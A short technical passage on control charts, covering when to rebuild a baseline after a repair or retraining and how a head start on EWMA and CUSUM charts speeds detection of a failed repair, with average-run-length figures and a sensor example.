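The old baseline still applies after a successful repair. If the user accepts a shift as permanent or retrains the model, the chart needs a new baseline, built from data collected after the change and excluding the new model's learning period.

A repair can also fail, and a chart restarted from its usual starting value takes as long to detect the remaining fault as it would to detect a new one. A head start shortens this delay for both CUSUM and EWMA charts. For an EWMA, Lucas and Saccucci run two charts at once, one starting halfway to the upper limit and the other halfway to the lower. If the mean is still too high, the upper chart is already partway to an alarm. If the repair worked, the two charts converge, and the user can drop one.

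For an EWMA chart with λ = 0.1 and an ARL0 of 500, a 50% head start cuts the average time to detect a 1σ shift from 10.3 observations to 6.87. It also lowers the ARL0 to 468. Nearly all of the extra false alarms come soon after the restart, so the chance of an early false alarm after a good repair is about 6%. A 75% head start cuts the delay to 4.56 observations but lowers the ARL0 to 382.

The sound sensor takes one reading a minute, so the head start saves about three minutes, which is not worth that extra risk of a wasted trip. With the same head start, a chart with one point a day detects a failed repair more than three days sooner.
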